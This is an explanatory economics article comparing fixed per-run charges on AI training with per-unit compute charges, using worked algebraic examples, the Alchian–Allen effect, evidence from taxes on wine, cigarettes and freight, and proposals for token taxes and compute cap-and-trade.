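# Fixed charges per AI training run and charges per unit of compute: effects on the size and number of runs

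## What is charged: training runs, clusters, developers or compute

Lawmakers in several countries are looking for ways to charge companies for developing artificial intelligence (AI). A government could impose a per-run charge, a fixed sum each time a developer trains a model, whatever the model's size. Or it could impose a compute charge, a fee for each unit of computing power used in training. The two can raise the same amount of money but give developers different incentives. Suppose the per-run charge is $1 million. A developer that makes ten small training runs owes $10 million, while one that uses the same total computing power in a single large run owes $1 million. Under a compute charge, both owe the same amount.

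A per-run charge gives a developer a reason to make fewer and larger runs, whether or not larger runs are better for the rest of the world. As of early December 2026, no government appears to levy a fixed sum per training run, so researchers cannot yet observe how strongly developers respond to one, or whether their response raises or lowers the harm that AI development does to other people. The evidence has to come from economic theory and from older industries, such as airports and nuclear power, that have long paid fixed charges.

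### Training runs, compute and clusters

The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips pass text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or update a model in this way. People dispute where one run ends and the next begins, which matters a lot to anyone charged per run.

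Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a rule of thumb gives the size of a run, C:

C ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

The 6 is the number of FLOP each parameter needs per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, estimates about 2 FLOP for making the prediction and twice that for working out the corrections afterwards. The rule is approximate. The multiplier in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, ranges from 5 to 8, with 6 as the working figure. A run therefore grows when the developer gives the model more parameters or more data. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount *Taxing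 Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives for Meta's Llama 3, would use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. California law treats a model as a "frontier model" above 10^26 FLOP, about eleven times as much.

A cluster is a group of linked AI chips that can train one model, usually in one data centre. Its size is measured in operations per second, whereas the size of a run is its total number of operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mistakenly describes the legal thresholds for training, which are totals, as operations per second. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report large runs and large clusters separately. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the reporting duty would have begun at 10^26 operations for a run and at a theoretical maximum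 of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

The number of clusters a developer owns is a very poor guide to how many training runs it makes. A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, working at its theoretical maximum, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters work more slowly, but even at a third of full speed the cluster could complete about ten such runs a year, one run ten times as large, or several thousand small ones.

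### Why a developer makes many runs

Most runs are experiments. Before a developer commits months of cluster time to a large model, it trains many small ones to learn how performance changes with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the method of splitting text into tokens, then extrapolates to the larger scale. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a collection of tasks built from earlier studies of this kind, includes one study with 196 separate runs or configurations. It gives total compute for three studies, and the largest total is 8.24 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a single frontier model in California. A fixed charge on every run would bill such a study many times for very little compute.

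After the experiments, developers do trial runs at intermediate sizes to find faults before they become expensive, and then the final run that produces the model. They then continue training the model by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specialised set of data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. Other companies do more of this training to fit the model to their own products. Faivre and Cen point out that almost all downstream companies have to do some training of this sort, and that a tax on any form of training may push them towards using off-the-shelf models.

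One model can be the product of many runs, and lawmakers have tended to write their definitions around the model. In the definition reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has nearly the same wording. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that in the European Union, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, but another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

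But more compute generally gives a better model, which favours large runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) contains a simple version of this trade-off, in which the model's prediction error falls as 1/x^k, where x is the compute and k is a positive number, and the cost of the compute rises linearly with x. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error by about a fifth and cost ten times as much. Since experiments and final runs compete for the same chips, a developer has to divide a limited amount of compute between the number of runs and the size of each, and a charge can change that decision.

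### Externalities and corrective taxes

An externality is a harm or cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. For example, the smoke from each tonne of coal a factory burns might cost its neighbours $20 in cleaning and doctors' bills. If the last tonne earns the owner $5 more than he pays for it, he burns it, and he and the neighbours together are $15 worse off. With a tax of $20 per tonne, he burns only the tonnes that earn him more than $20 above their price. A tax set equal to the harm from one more unit is called a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920 and, as Faivre and Cen recount, used factory smoke as an example.

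If the tax were instead a flat $5,000 a year for each factory, the owner would still burn the last tonne, since burning it would add nothing to his bill. The only effect the flat charge could have is to make him close the factory, if it was barely profitable. A corrective tax has to fall on something that rises and falls with the harm and that the payer can reduce.

The quantity that harm rises with is much less obvious for AI than for coal. Faivre and Cen list harms including higher electricity and water prices near data centres, emissions, easier cyberattacks, and catastrophic outcomes such as the loss of human control over AI systems. Power use rises with compute, whether a developer uses it for one run or a hundred. The danger from a very capable model may depend more on whether anyone trains it, and Faivre and Cen concede that estimates of capability, probability and expected harm for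 this danger are "inherently speculative". A government that cannot estimate the harm cannot set the correct rate, though it may still be able to tell which unit the harm follows.

### What the charge is for

Besides correcting harm, a charge can fund the regulator. In the United States, tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and Faivre and Cen suggest that a charge on AI could help fund AI oversight in the same way. The sums need not be large. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. If there were a hundred large runs a year (an invented number), an equal split would come to up to $100,000 a run. A fixed charge makes some sense for this purpose, provided that examining a small run takes the regulator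 about as much work as examining a large one.

Another reason to tax AI is to raise revenue, and many current proposals start from the fear that AI will replace workers whose wages governments now tax. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion from corporations in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund.

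Charges with different purposes call for different rates. A corrective rate should match the harm from one more unit, regardless of the revenue it raises. A charge that funds the regulator only has to cover a budget. A finance ministry would like a base that changes little when taxed, whereas a corrective tax needs one that responds. One charge can serve several purposes, as US fuel taxes do when they pay for highways and also make driving more expensive, but it will rarely serve them all equally well. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the discussion in Washington moved on to which tax to use before settling what lawmakers wanted a tax to do.

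### What can be counted

A tax's base is what the tax is charged on. How the base affects the choice between many small runs and a few large ones depends on whether the developer owes more when it adds a run and whether it owes more when it enlarges one. The table assumes a fixed sum per run, model, cluster or developer; a fixed rate per FLOP, chip or kilowatt-hour; and a percentage of the developer's revenue.

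| Base | The developer adds a run | The developer enlarges a run |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Bill rises by the full fixed sum | No change |
| Model | Rises only if the run counts as making a new model | No change |
| Cluster | No change while existing clusters have room | No change while the run fits on an existing cluster |
| Developer | No change | No change |
| FLOP | Rises in proportion to the new run's compute | Rises in proportion to the extra compute |
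| Chip | Rises only if the developer must buy more chips | Rises only if the developer must buy more chips |
| Kilowatt-hour | Rises with the electricity used | Rises with the electricity used |
| Revenue | Rises only if the run leads to more sales | Rises only if the larger run leads to more sales |

Of the charges considered here, only a charge per training run rises with every added run but never with the size of a run. A charge per model has nearly the same effect, depending on how the law defines a new model. Under the European rule, a developer could fine-tune its own model fifty times and still have one model.

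Fixed charges per cluster or per developer do not affect the choice between a few large runs and many small ones, at least until a developer runs out of computing capacity. They favour larger clusters and larger companies, because two clusters incur twice the charge of one cluster with the same total number of chips, and two small companies together pay twice what they would pay after a merger.

A charge on electricity is a fair stand-in for a charge on compute on a given chip, but newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity, so a developer's bill could fall while its compute rises. A charge on chips is due at purchase, and runs on those chips then incur no further charge. The effect of a charge on revenue depends largely on whose revenue the government taxes. Senator Ron Wyden's plan, in a white paper on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), is a low single-digit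 tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. A developer that rents its computing power would probably pay that tax through higher rent, so for that developer it would work much like a compute charge.

Proposals exist for nearly every row below the first. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax based on data centres' energy use, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (quoted in Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Taxes on compute itself have both supporters and critics. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing tokens instead, objects that a developer who finds a way to produce the same output with half the compute would pay half the tax while displacing just as much human work. That objection applies if the tax is meant to replace lost taxes on wages, but not if it is meant to price the electricity.

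*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is the broadest inventory of AI taxes. It groups them under data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general tax reform. The list includes a fee per data-centre facility, a chip tariff and a token tax, but no charge per training run. The 2024 Commerce Department proposal used the run as a unit, but only for reporting.

The rules now in force or about to start apply mostly to developers and models, and they impose duties more than charges. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended a similar approach, with registration, reporting and possibly licences. New York requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A federal bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement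 to Mandatory Access* would require providers to register each frontier model before putting it on the market.

Legal duties cost developers money, and some of that cost is the same whatever the size of the run. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) summarises an Illinois law that requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. The report is a cost per model, and the audit is a cost per developer. Neither is a payment to the state, but a developer deciding whether to train one more model would weigh the cost of the report as it would a fee of the same amount.

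## How a fixed charge per run changes the size and number of runs

A per-run charge can push a developer towards fewer, larger runs. The size of this effect depends on how much the developer gains from an extra run and how much it gains from a bigger one. The algebra below illustrates this for an invented developer, using assumed numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A developer with a fixed budget

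Suppose the developer has a budget M for training. It makes N runs, and each run uses an amount of compute C, at a price of p per unit. Each run also costs k whatever its size, because someone has to prepare the data, set up the run and test the finished model. (This k is a sum of money and has nothing to do with the exponent in *AI Cap-and-Trade*.) To the developer, the runs together are worth

A × N^a × C^b

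where A turns the result into dollars, and a and b set how quickly the returns diminish. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of runs makes them worth about 52% more. If b is 0.4, doubling the size of every run makes them worth about 32% more. For now, a is greater than b.

The government then charges F per run. One run costs pC + k + F, so the budget pays for

N = M / (pC + k + F)

runs. To find the best size, imagine that the developer makes every run 1% larger. The extra compute adds b% to the value of the runs. But each run now costs more, so the developer can afford fewer of them. If compute makes up half the cost of a run, a 1% larger run costs 0.5% more, and the developer makes about 0.5% fewer runs, which takes 0.5 × a% off their value. Enlarging the runs pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when

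pC / (pC + k + F) = b / a

At the best size, then, compute always makes up the same share of a run's cost, which here is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Rearranging gives the size and number of runs:

C = b(k + F) / ((a − b)p)

N = M(a − b) / (a(k + F))

With a budget M of $900 million, a fixed cost k of $10 million per run and no charge, the developer makes 30 runs with $20 million of compute each. It spends $600 million on compute and $300 million on the fixed costs. A charge of $5 million per run raises the fixed part of each run's cost from $10 million to $15 million. Compute per run then has to rise from $20 million to $30 million to remain two-thirds of the total. Each run now costs $45 million, and the budget pays for 20 of them.

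The developer still uses $600 million of compute, but in fewer, larger runs. It spends $100 million less on fixed costs, because it prepares and tests ten fewer runs, and that $100 million goes to the government instead. The runs are worth about 8% less to the developer than before.

Total compute stays exactly the same only because of the formula for value, and a different formula could make it rise or fall somewhat. Runs would grow under a wider range of formulas, but the developer gains less from larger runs than the change from $20 million to $30 million suggests. If it had kept its runs at $20 million of compute and made fewer of them (25 or 26), together they would have been worth only about 1% less than the 20 larger runs. A modest inconvenience in making larger runs could outweigh that difference.

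The effect on run size also depends heavily on the ratio of F to k, which is what a run costs the developer before any compute. A charge of $5 million makes each run 50% larger if k is $10 million, 10% larger if k is $50 million, and six times as large if k is $1 million.

### When the developer can change its budget

A company can usually spend less on training if training becomes less profitable. Suppose this developer keeps adding runs until one more would earn less than it costs, and A is set so that the developer spends exactly $900 million without a charge. The runs are then worth $1.5 billion to it, and its profit is $600 million.

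The rule for size doesn't change, because compute makes up two-thirds of a run's cost at any budget. With a charge of $5 million, each run again has $30 million of compute. The number of runs falls further than before. An extra run adds a/N of the total value, and the developer stops when this equals the run's cost, pC + k + F. Solving for N shows that the number of runs is proportional to

(k + F)^(−(1 − b)/(1 − a))

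and with these values of a and b the exponent is −1.5. When k + F rises by half, the number falls from 30 to about 16. Total compute falls from $600 million to about $490 million.

Larger charges continue the pattern (all sums in millions of dollars, runs rounded to whole numbers):

| Charge per run | Compute per run | Runs, fixed budget | Total compute, fixed budget | Runs, flexible budget | Total compute, flexible budget |
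|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 600 | 30 | 600 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 600 | 16 | 490 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 600 | 11 | 424 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 600 | 6 | 346 |

A per-run charge can reduce total compute by reducing the number of runs, even though the remaining runs grow. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether harm depends on total compute or on the size of the largest run. The charge also reduces the developer's profit by more than the government collects. At $5 million per run, profit falls by about $110 million and the government collects about $82 million. The difference of about $28 million is a net loss unless the charge reduces harm by at least that much. A charge per unit of compute would enter the same equations through p, and the developer would respond to it quite differently.

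### When one run is best

The assumption that a is greater than b does a lot of work. Write T for total compute, N × C. The value of the runs is then

A × N^(a − b) × T^b

which separates how much compute the developer uses from how finely it divides it. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, dividing the same compute among twice as many runs makes it worth about 15% more. The developer weighs this against paying k again for each added run, and F as well if there is a charge.

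If a is less than or equal to b, dividing the compute among several runs adds nothing to its value and may reduce it. Since each extra run still costs k, the developer makes one run. A per-run charge then affects only whether the developer makes that run, and gives it no reason to make the run larger. Suppose the developer can choose its budget, the run is worth $100 million, b is 0.4, and k is $10 million. The developer spends $40 million on compute and keeps $50 million. With a charge of $5 million, it still spends $40 million on compute and keeps $45 million. The charge would have to exceed $50 million to stop the run. If the budget were fixed instead, the charge would come out of the money for compute, and the run would shrink slightly.

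A high enough charge puts even the developer with 30 runs in this position. If its budget stays at $900 million, it is down to a single run with $600 million of compute once the charge reaches $290 million. Raising the charge further makes that run smaller.

### Good apples and large runs

Economists have long known a version of this effect. In their textbook *University Economics* (1964), Armen Alchian and William Allen claimed that adding the same fixed cost to the prices of two similar goods leads people to buy relatively more of the better one. This is the Alchian–Allen effect, often called "shipping the good apples out" after an example from Washington State.

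In 1975 a reader asked the *Seattle Times* why local shops sold such small, old-looking apples when the state grew such large ones. *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, by Borcherding and Silberberg, reprints the answer that one of them sent to the newspaper. Suppose a good apple costs 10 cents in Seattle and a poor one costs 5 cents, so a good apple costs as much as two poor ones. Shipping either kind east adds 5 cents, which makes the prices there 15 cents and 10 cents. A good apple then costs only as much as one and a half poor ones, so Easterners eat a higher proportion of good apples.

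A fixed charge per run makes large runs cheaper relative to small ones. In the example, a run with $60 million of compute costs $70 million altogether and a run with $20 million of compute costs $30 million, a ratio of 2.33. A charge of $5 million on each run raises the costs to $75 million and $35 million, and the ratio falls to 2.14. Large runs are like the good apples that Borcherding and Silberberg discuss, at least in that they cost more. Borcherding and Silberberg mention a "per item" tax, alongside transport, as a case that the effect covers. They also point out that houses on expensive plots tend to be fancier. This is perhaps the closest parallel, since the charge is like the price of the plot and the compute is like the house.

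It isn't obvious why the ratio should matter. A post on Econlib, an economics website, applies the effect to a couple choosing between a $100 hotel and a $400 one. If they also have to pay $200 for childcare, the totals are $300 and $600, so choosing the expensive hotel costs twice as much instead of four times as much. A commenter objected that the better hotel costs $300 more either way, so a rational couple should ignore the babysitting when picking a hotel.

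The objection seems right for a couple who will go away for exactly one night. But if they have a yearly budget for nights away, one night in the expensive hotel uses as much of it as four nights in the cheap one when they have no children, and only as much as two when they do. The fixed cost changes the choice of quality when people can trade quantity against quality. A developer that makes only one run cannot make this trade, so it does not enlarge the run in response to a charge.

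Another objection came from John Gould and Joel Segall in 1969. They showed that the effect does not follow from the law of demand (the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises) once there is a third good to spend money on. Borcherding and Silberberg agree, and work out what it takes for the effect to hold. Let good 1 be the better quality and good 2 the standard one, at prices p1 and p2, and let good 3 be everything else. Write e12 for the percentage change in purchases of good 1 when the price of good 2 rises by 1%, and so on for the other pairs. If the buyer's real income stays the same, adding a small fixed cost to both prices changes the ratio of good 1 to good 2 in proportion to

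(e11 − e21)(1/p1 − 1/p2) + (e23 − e13)/p2

The product at the start, which is the pull towards quality in the apple story, is positive if the two goods are substitutes, because both brackets are negative. The remaining term can have either sign, depending on whether the better or the standard good is the closer substitute for everything else that people buy. When the two qualities are close substitutes, the pull towards quality is very large and the remaining term is small, so Borcherding and Silberberg expect the effect to hold for goods like two grades of apple.

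The developer in the example meets this condition because its runs are assumed to differ only in size. Real developers may not meet it. A small company that faces a charge on fine-tuning might make no runs and use someone else's model instead, which Faivre and Cen suggest could happen under a tax on any form of training.

### Per-unit taxes and quality

The economist Yoram Barzel applied similar reasoning to taxes in 1976. Ljunge (2011) explains in *Do Taxes Produce Better Wine?* that a per-unit tax falls on the quantity of a good but not its quality. A tax of $1 per pack of cigarettes is the same for a cheap pack and a premium one. Barzel predicted that a per-unit tax would raise the average quality that people buy, and that an ad valorem tax (a percentage of the price) would not, because it raises the price of every quality in the same proportion. A charge per training run closely resembles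 a per-unit tax, because it depends on the number of runs and not on what the developer puts into each one.

Most tests support Barzel's prediction. Ljunge reports that a 1978 study and Barzel's own work on cigarette prices supported it, but that Sumner and Ward rejected it in 1981. Sobel and Garrett tested it more directly in 1997 and found that the market share of premium cigarettes rose with per-unit taxes but did not respond significantly to percentage taxes. Barzel found no support in the gasoline market, but *Excise Taxation and Product Quality* applies the market-share test to better gasoline data and reports that premium and mid-grade fuel gain share when the per-unit tax rises.

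Ljunge's own test covers wine in 32 US states and the District of Columbia from 1995 to 2000. He treated imported wine as high quality and domestic wine as low quality, and measured how the imported share moved when a state changed its tax per gallon. The average tax was 71 cents a gallon, or about 14 cents a bottle. He estimates that it raised the imported share by 1.35 percentage points, from a base of roughly 16%.

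The result is suggestive, but the classification is crude because, as Ljunge concedes, some domestic wines are expensive. He found no significant effect of sales taxes, which are percentage taxes, but his estimate is so imprecise that their effect could be larger than that of the tax per gallon. The wine data therefore support the first half of Barzel's prediction better than the second.

Ljunge also describes an easily overlooked drawback of the tax. It leads some buyers to choose better wine than they would have without it, when they would rather have spent the difference on something else. Likewise, without the charge, the developer with $30 million runs would have preferred more runs at $20 million each.

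### Freight costs and the price of exports

The largest test of the Alchian–Allen effect uses international trade, where freight is roughly the fixed cost and tariffs are percentage taxes. *Shipping the Good Apples Out?* (Hummels and Skiba, 2003; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004) studied the 1994 imports of the United States and five South American countries from all exporting countries, in more than 5,000 categories of goods. The data include the value, weight, freight bill and tariff for each flow of goods.

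Customs records do not include quality, so Hummels and Skiba inferred it from price. For each category of goods from each exporter, they compared the average price per kilogram, before freight, across destinations. They interpreted a higher price at one destination as a sign that a higher-quality mix of goods went there.

Hummels and Skiba first checked whether freight behaves like a fixed cost. Many trade models assume that it is proportional to the value of the goods, as if part of the cargo melted on the way (the "iceberg" assumption). Proportional freight would leave relative prices unchanged, so there would be no Alchian–Allen effect. They found that goods with a 10% higher price cost only about 6% more to ship, so freight lies between a fixed cost and a proportional one. In a narrower sample of US shipments, with less variety inside each category, it was closer to a fixed cost.

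Hummels and Skiba next estimated how freight affects the mix of goods. Expensive goods cost more to insure and handle, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of price on freight for the effect of freight on price. They therefore used only the part of the freight cost that distance and shipment weight could predict. A 10% rise in freight went with a rise of roughly 8% to 14% in the average price of the goods, depending on the method. Tariffs had the opposite effect, as the theory implies. Hummels and Skiba write that doubling tariffs lowers average prices by 146% to 256%, which is impossible because no price can fall by more than 100%. The figures make sense as responses to small changes, so that a tariff that raises import prices by 1% lowers the average price before freight by about 1.5% to 2.6%.

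They found the effect of freight in every broad group of goods, and it was strongest where prices within a category varied most. They also considered whether exporters with market power might be charging more in some countries for identical goods. To explain even the lowest freight estimate that way, prices would have to be 34 times the cost of production, so differences in quality are the more plausible explanation for most of the pattern.

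*Weight-Based Quality Specialization* (Lashkaripour, 2020) points out that Hummels and Skiba knew the total weight of each shipment but not the number of items, so they had to assume that all items in a category weigh the same. Using Colombian and US records that include item counts, Lashkaripour found that heavier versions of a product tend to be better, and that an item 10% heavier costs about 7% more to make and over 13% more to transport. Freight per item is therefore close to proportional to price per item, the assumption that Hummels and Skiba had rejected. But *A test of the Alchian–Allen conjecture with transaction-level trade data* (Choi and Minondo, 2020) used records of individual imports into Kosovo and again found that freight rises much less than proportionally with price, and that import prices rise with freight and fall with tariffs.

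A per-run charge is fixed by definition, so the dispute over whether freight is really a fixed cost per item matters less for it. Lashkaripour's evidence shows that distant exporters ship lighter goods and goods with more value per kilogram. They cut weight because it raises their freight bill, and put more into features that raise the bill less. A developer that pays per run might likewise put more of everything into each run, including staff time and better data as well as compute.

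The trade and tax studies are decent evidence for the direction of the effect but provide very little evidence of its size for AI. This is because the responses of wine drinkers and importers depend on how readily they switch between qualities, and nobody has measured how readily developers switch between small and large runs.

### What the model leaves out

All N runs in the model are the same size and do the same job, but real developers run many small experiments and a few large runs. Suppose a developer runs 100 experiments at $1 million each and then a final run at $100 million. A charge of $5 million per run raises the cost of the experiments from $100 million to $600 million, and that of the final run from $100 million to $105 million. The developer would surely run fewer experiments.

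The effect on the final run is less clear. Borcherding and Silberberg's argument requires the two goods to be close substitutes, but experiments are a poor substitute for a final run because their purpose is to find out how to do that run well. A developer that ran fewer experiments could put the money it saved into a larger final run, or it could decide that a $100 million run is too risky without those experiments and make a smaller one. The model doesn't determine which would happen, and the answer probably differs between developers.

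The example also leaves out time. Suppose the 30 original runs follow one another on a single cluster and take 12 days each. The 20 larger runs would take 18 days each, so both sets would take 360 days, but the developer would have fewer chances to learn from one run before starting the next. If it needs each result within 15 days, perhaps to keep up with a competitor, it can use at most $25 million of compute per run on that cluster. With the fixed budget of $900 million it could then afford 22 or 23 runs, and total compute would fall to about $560 million. Because the deadline limits the size of runs, the charge would reduce total compute even though the budget had not changed.

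The model also assumes that the developer can buy any amount of compute at the price p. Chips are often scarce, and many developers own theirs or have paid for them in advance. Suppose the developer with the flexible budget already has exactly the chips it needs for its $600 million of compute and can't sell or rent them out. Using less compute would save it nothing, so it would only decide how many runs to divide the compute among. A charge of $5 million per run would lead it to make about 18 runs with about $33 million of compute each. Its runs would be larger than those of a developer that buys compute as it goes, and its total compute would not fall. If it could rent out its idle chips, each run would cost it the rent it gave up, and it would be back to about 16 runs with $30 million each.

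## How a charge per unit of compute changes the size and number of runs

A charge on compute works through the price p. If the government adds t to the price of each unit, a run costs (p + t)C + k. The developer follows the same rule as before, so spending on compute, now including the charge, should make up b/a of the cost of a run. This gives

C = bk / ((a − b)(p + t))

N = M(a − b) / (ak)

The charge appears in the first formula but not in the second, so with a fixed budget it makes runs smaller without changing their number.

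### Thirty smaller runs

Take the developer with $900 million to spend, and set t at 20% of p. Each run still costs $30 million, of which $20 million goes on compute. But only $16.7 million of that now pays for compute, and the other $3.3 million goes to the government. The developer makes 30 runs, and its total compute falls from $600 million to $500 million. (Sums for compute here and below are at the price before the charge.)

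The government collects $100 million from the compute charge, the same amount it raised with a charge of $5 million per run, when the developer made 20 runs with $30 million of compute each. The developer is slightly better off with the compute charge, which reduces the value of its runs to it by about 7%, compared with 8% under the per-run charge.

A charge on compute makes large runs relatively more expensive, the reverse of the Alchian–Allen effect. Without any charge, a run with $60 million of compute costs 2.33 times as much as a run with $20 million. A 20% charge on compute raises the two costs to $82 million and $34 million, and the ratio to 2.41. A tax at one rate on the whole cost of a run, including staff and testing, would leave the ratio unchanged. If that rate were set to raise the same $100 million, the developer would keep its runs at $20 million of compute and make about 27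 of them.

The difference between the charges is greater for the developer with 100 experiments at $1 million each and a final run at $100 million. The $5 million per-run charge falls almost entirely on the experiments. A 20% compute charge adds $20 million to the total cost of the experiments and $20 million to the cost of the final run, if all of that spending is on compute.

The number of runs stays at exactly 30 because of the formula for value. If a run with less than $20 million of compute were useless, perhaps because the model would be too weak to sell, each run would cost $34 million with the charge, and the budget would cover only 26 runs.

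### When the developer can change its budget

If the developer can spend less on training, it also makes fewer runs. The number is then proportional to

(p + t)^(−b/(1 − a))

and with these values of a and b the exponent is −1. A 20% charge reduces the number of runs from 30 to 25, each with $16.7 million of compute. Total compute falls to $417 million, compared with $490 million under the $5 million per-run charge, although the two raise nearly the same revenue ($83 million and $82 million). The developer's profit falls by $100 million, so the net loss, before counting any reduction in harm, is about $17 million, compared with $28 million for the per-run charge.

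The table shows larger charges, with sums in millions of dollars and runs rounded to whole numbers.

| Charge on compute | Compute per run | Runs, fixed budget | Total compute, fixed budget | Runs, flexible budget | Total compute, flexible budget | Revenue, flexible budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 600 | 30 | 600 | 0 |
| 10% | 18.2 | 30 | 545 | 27 | 496 | 50 |
| 20% | 16.7 | 30 | 500 | 25 | 417 | 83 |
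| 50% | 13.3 | 30 | 400 | 20 | 267 | 133 |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 300 | 15 | 150 | 150 |
| 200% | 6.7 | 30 | 200 | 10 | 67 | 133 |

Revenue peaks at a charge of 100%, where the developer cuts its compute by three-quarters. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, argue more generally that slowing AI conflicts with raising money from it, because a tax that sharply reduces an activity also shrinks the tax base.

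A compute charge also affects developers that make only one run, while a per-run charge mostly doesn't. For the developer whose single run is worth $100 million and uses $40 million of compute, a charge of $5 million per run left the size of the run unchanged. A 20% charge on compute shrinks the run by about a quarter, to $29.5 million of compute, and raises $5.9 million.

### Chips that the developer already owns

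So far the whole charge has been added to the price of compute. Suppose instead that the developer already has enough chips for exactly $600 million of compute and can't sell them or rent them out. Leaving a dollar's worth of chip time idle would save it 20 cents in charges but lose it about a dollar's worth of results, so it keeps the chips busy. The charge is the same however it divides the compute, so it still makes 30 runs of $20 million each. It pays $120 million in charges, and its runs don't change until it next orders chips. By contrast, a charge of $5 million per run led a developer in this position to switch straight away to about 18 larger runs.

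Something similar could happen across a whole market. If the supply of chips is more or less fixed for a year or two, a charge on everyone's compute should push rents down until all the chips are in use again. Chip owners would then bear most of the charge, and p + t would end up close to the old p. Later, companies would buy fewer chips because owning them would be less profitable, and the price would rise.

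The effect of a charge also depends on whether the law sets it as a sum per FLOP or as a percentage of the price of compute. A fixed sum per FLOP that equals 20% of the price today would equal 40% if the price halved. Faivre and Cen think a percentage is more natural for compute that a company buys from a data centre, because compute varies in value. But a developer using its own chips has no purchase price to take a percentage of, so its charge would have to be a sum per unit.

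### Taxing chips, their use or their output

People use "compute tax" to mean several different things. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish a tax on a stock, such as the chips a company owns, from a tax on a flow, such as the services those chips produce. Ramzanali's list includes one of each, a tax on computer equipment and a tax on cloud computing. Korinek and Lockwood class compute taxes as taxes on capital. They class a token tax, which is charged on a model's output, as a tax on consumption if only final users pay it.

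Korinek and Lockwood ask which of these taxes a government should use if AI erodes its revenue from wages. In the first of the two stages they imagine, machines displace much human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and governments should rely on consumption taxes. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) produces most of the output and absorbs a growing share of it, so governments have to tax the AGI's capital directly. Compute taxes belong mainly to this stage. In a simple version of their model, the best rate for the tax on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4% a year.

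Korinek and Lockwood reject compute taxes for the first stage because of a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A tax on something that firms use to make other things leads them to produce in a more expensive way, whereas a tax on the finished product can raise revenue without that waste. A training run is an intermediate step in making other products. So although a charge per FLOP is a charge on a flow, it falls on production, and they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, they liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI developer. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

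A yearly tax on chips raises the price of compute for anyone deciding whether to buy more, but it doesn't depend on how much the owner uses them, so it gives the owner no reason to leave them idle. A token tax doesn't change p. It lowers A, the factor that turns the results of the runs into dollars, because the developer sells less or keeps less from each sale. If A fell by 10%, the developer with a flexible budget would make 23 runs instead of 30, each still with $20 million of compute. With a fixed budget, the number and size of the runs would stay the same.

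*Position*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, makes the fullest case for a token tax. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. Business customers would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below a threshold. Each country would collect the tax on use by customers there, so countries that host no AI companies would also receive revenue.

Counting tokens is hard. The same sentence becomes a different number of tokens in different models and languages, and an AI company could under-report its count to lower its tax bill. Irwin, Wu and Barez want cloud providers to check the count using their logs. If that failed, the tax authority would assume an average number of tokens for that type of model, and as a last resort the company would have to open its model to auditors. Irwin, Wu and Barez concede that the first two steps are unsolved problems, so for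 now every audit would need the third. They also accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, and would welcome combining it with a token tax.

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or on calls to a model mostly doesn't apply to training. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute would apply to both training and inference (running the finished model).

### Tradable allowances

A government can also put a price on compute by limiting it. In a cap-and-trade system, companies receive a limited number of allowances, must hold enough to cover what they use, and can buy and sell them. Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose such a system in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. The government would give free allowances, measured in units of power, to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP.

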